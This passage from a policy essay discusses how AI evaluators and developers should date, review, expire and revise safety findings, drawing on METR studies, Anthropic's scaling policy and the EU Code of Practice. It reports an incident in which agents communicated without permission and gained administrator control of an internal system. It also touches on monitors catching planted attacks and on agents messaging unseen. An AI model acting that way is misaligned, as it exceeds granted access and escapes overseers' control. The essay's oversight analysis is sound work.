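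*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes posts claiming that METR's follow-up had found an 18% productivity boost. The 18% is an estimate of the time saved by the ten returning programmers only. A person who finishes in 18% less time does 22% more work an hour, so the claim would have been wrong even if the estimate had been precise. METR was also firmer in its progress report for that winter than in its research post, writing that newer models appeared to cause "material acceleration" while warning that the method had become unreliable.

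By the time of the follow-up, the tools had improved and the method had become less reliable. The follow-up did not show that the 2025 result was false, but the original report needs a notice about both changes. It could read: "This result covers tools available from February to June 2025. Later tools probably speed up similar programmers, but METR has no reliable estimate of how much."

METR considered shorter and better-paid trials, surveys, records of real work, and experiments with fixed tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot of a fixed-task experiment. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

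This design avoids the refusals, because everyone gets an AI model and nobody can withhold a task. But the pilot measured only how much more useful Fable 5 was than Opus 4.6 on one task, not how fast either group would have worked without AI. The 1.8 therefore isn't comparable to the earlier 19% slowdown, even though METR obtained both by measuring people who work with AI.

### Schedules and triggers

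An evaluator can update findings on fixed dates or in response to events. A fixed schedule is harder to evade because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem or admitting to one, but findings can become outdated between reports. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six.

Anthropic uses both schedules and thresholds. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has committed it since February 2026 to publish a risk report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Its February and August 2026 reports were about six months apart, at the long end of that range. The August conclusions about automated research covered models as of 15 July, and METR's review of them came out in November. If horizons double every four months, they would have roughly doubled between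 the coverage date and the review.

A report's coverage date is more informative than its publication date. If a developer reports every six months and takes one month to write each report, the newest public evidence will be seven months old just before the next report appears. A report should also name the version of the policy it applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a week before the August report's coverage date.

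Schedules can also lead to hasty work. Anthropic's original policy called for tests at least every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. Frequent testing does leave less time for this work, although a developer also has an interest in being tested less often. A brief check between full assessments would have kept some of the benefit of the three-month rule.

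Four events should trigger an earlier update:

- **A new model.** The evaluator should check whether the old argument covers it. This includes a new version under an old name, such as the later, more capable version of Mythos Preview.
- **A capability jump.** A score far above the expected trend can bring the expiry date forward even if no limit has been crossed.
- **An incident.** The evaluator should check whether the event contradicts any assumption in the argument, even if nobody was harmed.
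- **A failed safeguard.** Every conclusion that relied on the safeguard is in doubt until someone repairs and retests it.

Triggers depend on someone recognising the event and acting on it. OpenAI had already noticed agents communicating without permission when an outage on 4 July 2026 revealed that they had gained administrator control of an internal system. It still resumed the tests three days later, after making repairs. If a rule had suspended the safety argument for the tests after such an outage, someone would have had to explain why the agents would not try again. Staff who had judged an earlier warning harmless could have misjudged this one too, so the rule might have failed, but they would have had to put their reasons in writing.

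The EU's Code of Practice combines the two approaches. A signatory must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Possible grounds include a serious incident, a material change in what the model can do, and new evidence that the original tests were unsound. If the developer plans the change itself, it must update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the European AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model and its use have not changed.

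Those updates must record what changed and why. But they go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary or nothing, so an outsider who relied on the original conclusion might never learn that the developer had revised it. The exception for unchanged models also leaves a gap, because attackers' methods can improve while the model stays the same. The duty to react to new evidence should cover this, provided the developer looks for that evidence.

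Research on safety cases offers a more precise way to organise triggers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed that AI developers keep "dynamic" safety cases, using methods from the self-driving car industry. The developer attaches a measurable indicator to each claim and monitors it after release. When an indicator passes its limit, the monitoring system identifies which parts of the argument need review.

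Suppose a developer records which claims each of its conclusions depends on. One conclusion might depend on three claims: the developer's agents have a time horizon below 20 hours, its monitor catches at least 95% of planted attacks, and no agent can reach the internet. If a test shows that the monitor now catches only 80%, the developer can see which conclusions depend on the monitor and leave the others alone. Without that record, it would have to reread the whole report, or might assume that the failure didn't matter.

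A dynamic safety case works only as well as the indicators the developer chooses. None of the three indicators in this example would change if agents began passing messages between themselves inside the company's network. People therefore still need to reread the whole argument from time to time and ask what it leaves out.

### An update procedure and its costs

A workable procedure for an independent evaluator could have six steps:

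1. **At publication,** give every conclusion a coverage date, an expiry date and a list of the facts that would overturn it.
2. **Each month, and whenever a developer releases a model,** check the list against new evidence.
3. **Within two working days of a trigger,** mark the affected conclusions as "under review", before anyone knows whether they are wrong.
4. **Within 30 days,** confirm, amend or withdraw them, and state which of the four reasons applies. If the evidence isn't ready, publish a new deadline.
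5. **On the expiry date,** mark any conclusion that nobody has renewed as expired.
6. **After every change,** keep the old version at its original address, with a link to a dated log.

Step 5 matters most because, under current practice, a report that nobody has touched for a year looks the same as one that somebody checked yesterday. An expired conclusion may still be true, but readers know that nobody is vouching for it. A hypothetical notice could be this short: "Expired 20 May 2026. This conclusion covered models in use on 20 February. METR has not assessed later models, and the original finding for the earlier ones is unchanged."

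The procedure is practical only if most checks are small. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 27.5 working weeks of staff time. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would take 440 working weeks a year, or about ten people working full time. A two-day check of each company every month would take about 19 working weeks a year, less than half of one person's time. Evaluators could reserve the full assessment for cases where a quick check reveals a problem or an important conclusion is about to expire.

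Developers' staff would also have to answer questions more often, and a conclusion marked "under review" might worry customers even if the evaluator later confirmed it. Evaluators would need continued access after publication, which many agreements don't provide. If a developer ends that access, the evaluator should let its conclusions expire and tell readers why.

### Tired readers and moving thresholds

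Constant revision could make people stop paying attention. If an evaluator issues 200 notices a year and five of them change a conclusion, readers will soon ignore all 200. Frequent corrections also let anyone who wants to dismiss a warning say that the evaluator keeps changing its mind.

This is a good reason to record every small correction in a log for specialists, but alert readers only when a conclusion changes. METR's March correction belonged in the log because it made little difference to the trend and left the new figures inside the old intervals. It would have justified an alert if it had moved Opus 4.6 across a limit that a developer was relying on the model to stay below.

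Repeated revisions in the same direction can also reveal a flaw in the forecasting method. Good forecasts should be revised upwards about as often as downwards, because a forecaster who can predict the next revision should make it now. Cotra acknowledges a repeated error in one direction by using "again" in the title. METR's published doubling times have also shortened with each revision, though partly because the later estimates cover more recent periods. An evaluator that finds such a pattern should correct its method as well as its latest estimate.

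Drifting thresholds are a more serious problem than tired readers. If a developer raised a 40-hour limit by 25% at each of three reviews, the limit would almost double, to 78 hours, though no single increase would look dramatic. Each increase might have a sensible justification, such as a better monitor, but a developer is most likely to look for one when one of its models is about to exceed the limit.

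Changing the measurement can also move a threshold. METR's new tasks raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214. If a developer had set a three-hour limit on the old scale, GPT-5 would have crossed it without becoming any more capable. The developer could fairly convert the limit to the new scale, but it should base the conversion on models far from the limit and publish it before testing the next model.

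Changes in wording are harder to spot. In 2024 Anthropic described a dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one, measured at the *average* rate from early 2018 to early 2024. The July 2026 version that Cotra quotes still requires a doubling, but of the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, so progress must be faster to cross the threshold.

A threshold can also stay the same while its consequences become weaker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the February 2026 version, according to GovAI, crossing the automated research threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and does not treat them as hard commitments.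 A reader who tracked only whether Anthropic had crossed its thresholds would have missed this change, though a company competing with less careful rivals may have good reasons to make it.

Anthropic keeps dated versions of its policy and a log of changes, which makes these comparisons possible. In the entry for 2 April 2026, the company said it had reworded two passages that readers found unclear. It also replaced its goal of launching ambitious research projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, because it had launched them. The log lets readers distinguish a goal that changed because the company met it from one that changed because the company was about to miss it.

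Evaluators can limit drift in thresholds by judging each model against both the old threshold and the new one for a year after any change. If a model passes only under the new one, readers will see that the change decided the result. Developers could also agree to get an outside body's approval before loosening a threshold, while remaining free to tighten one immediately. This would sometimes delay a reasonable correction, but a developer that still met the old threshold would lose nothing by waiting.
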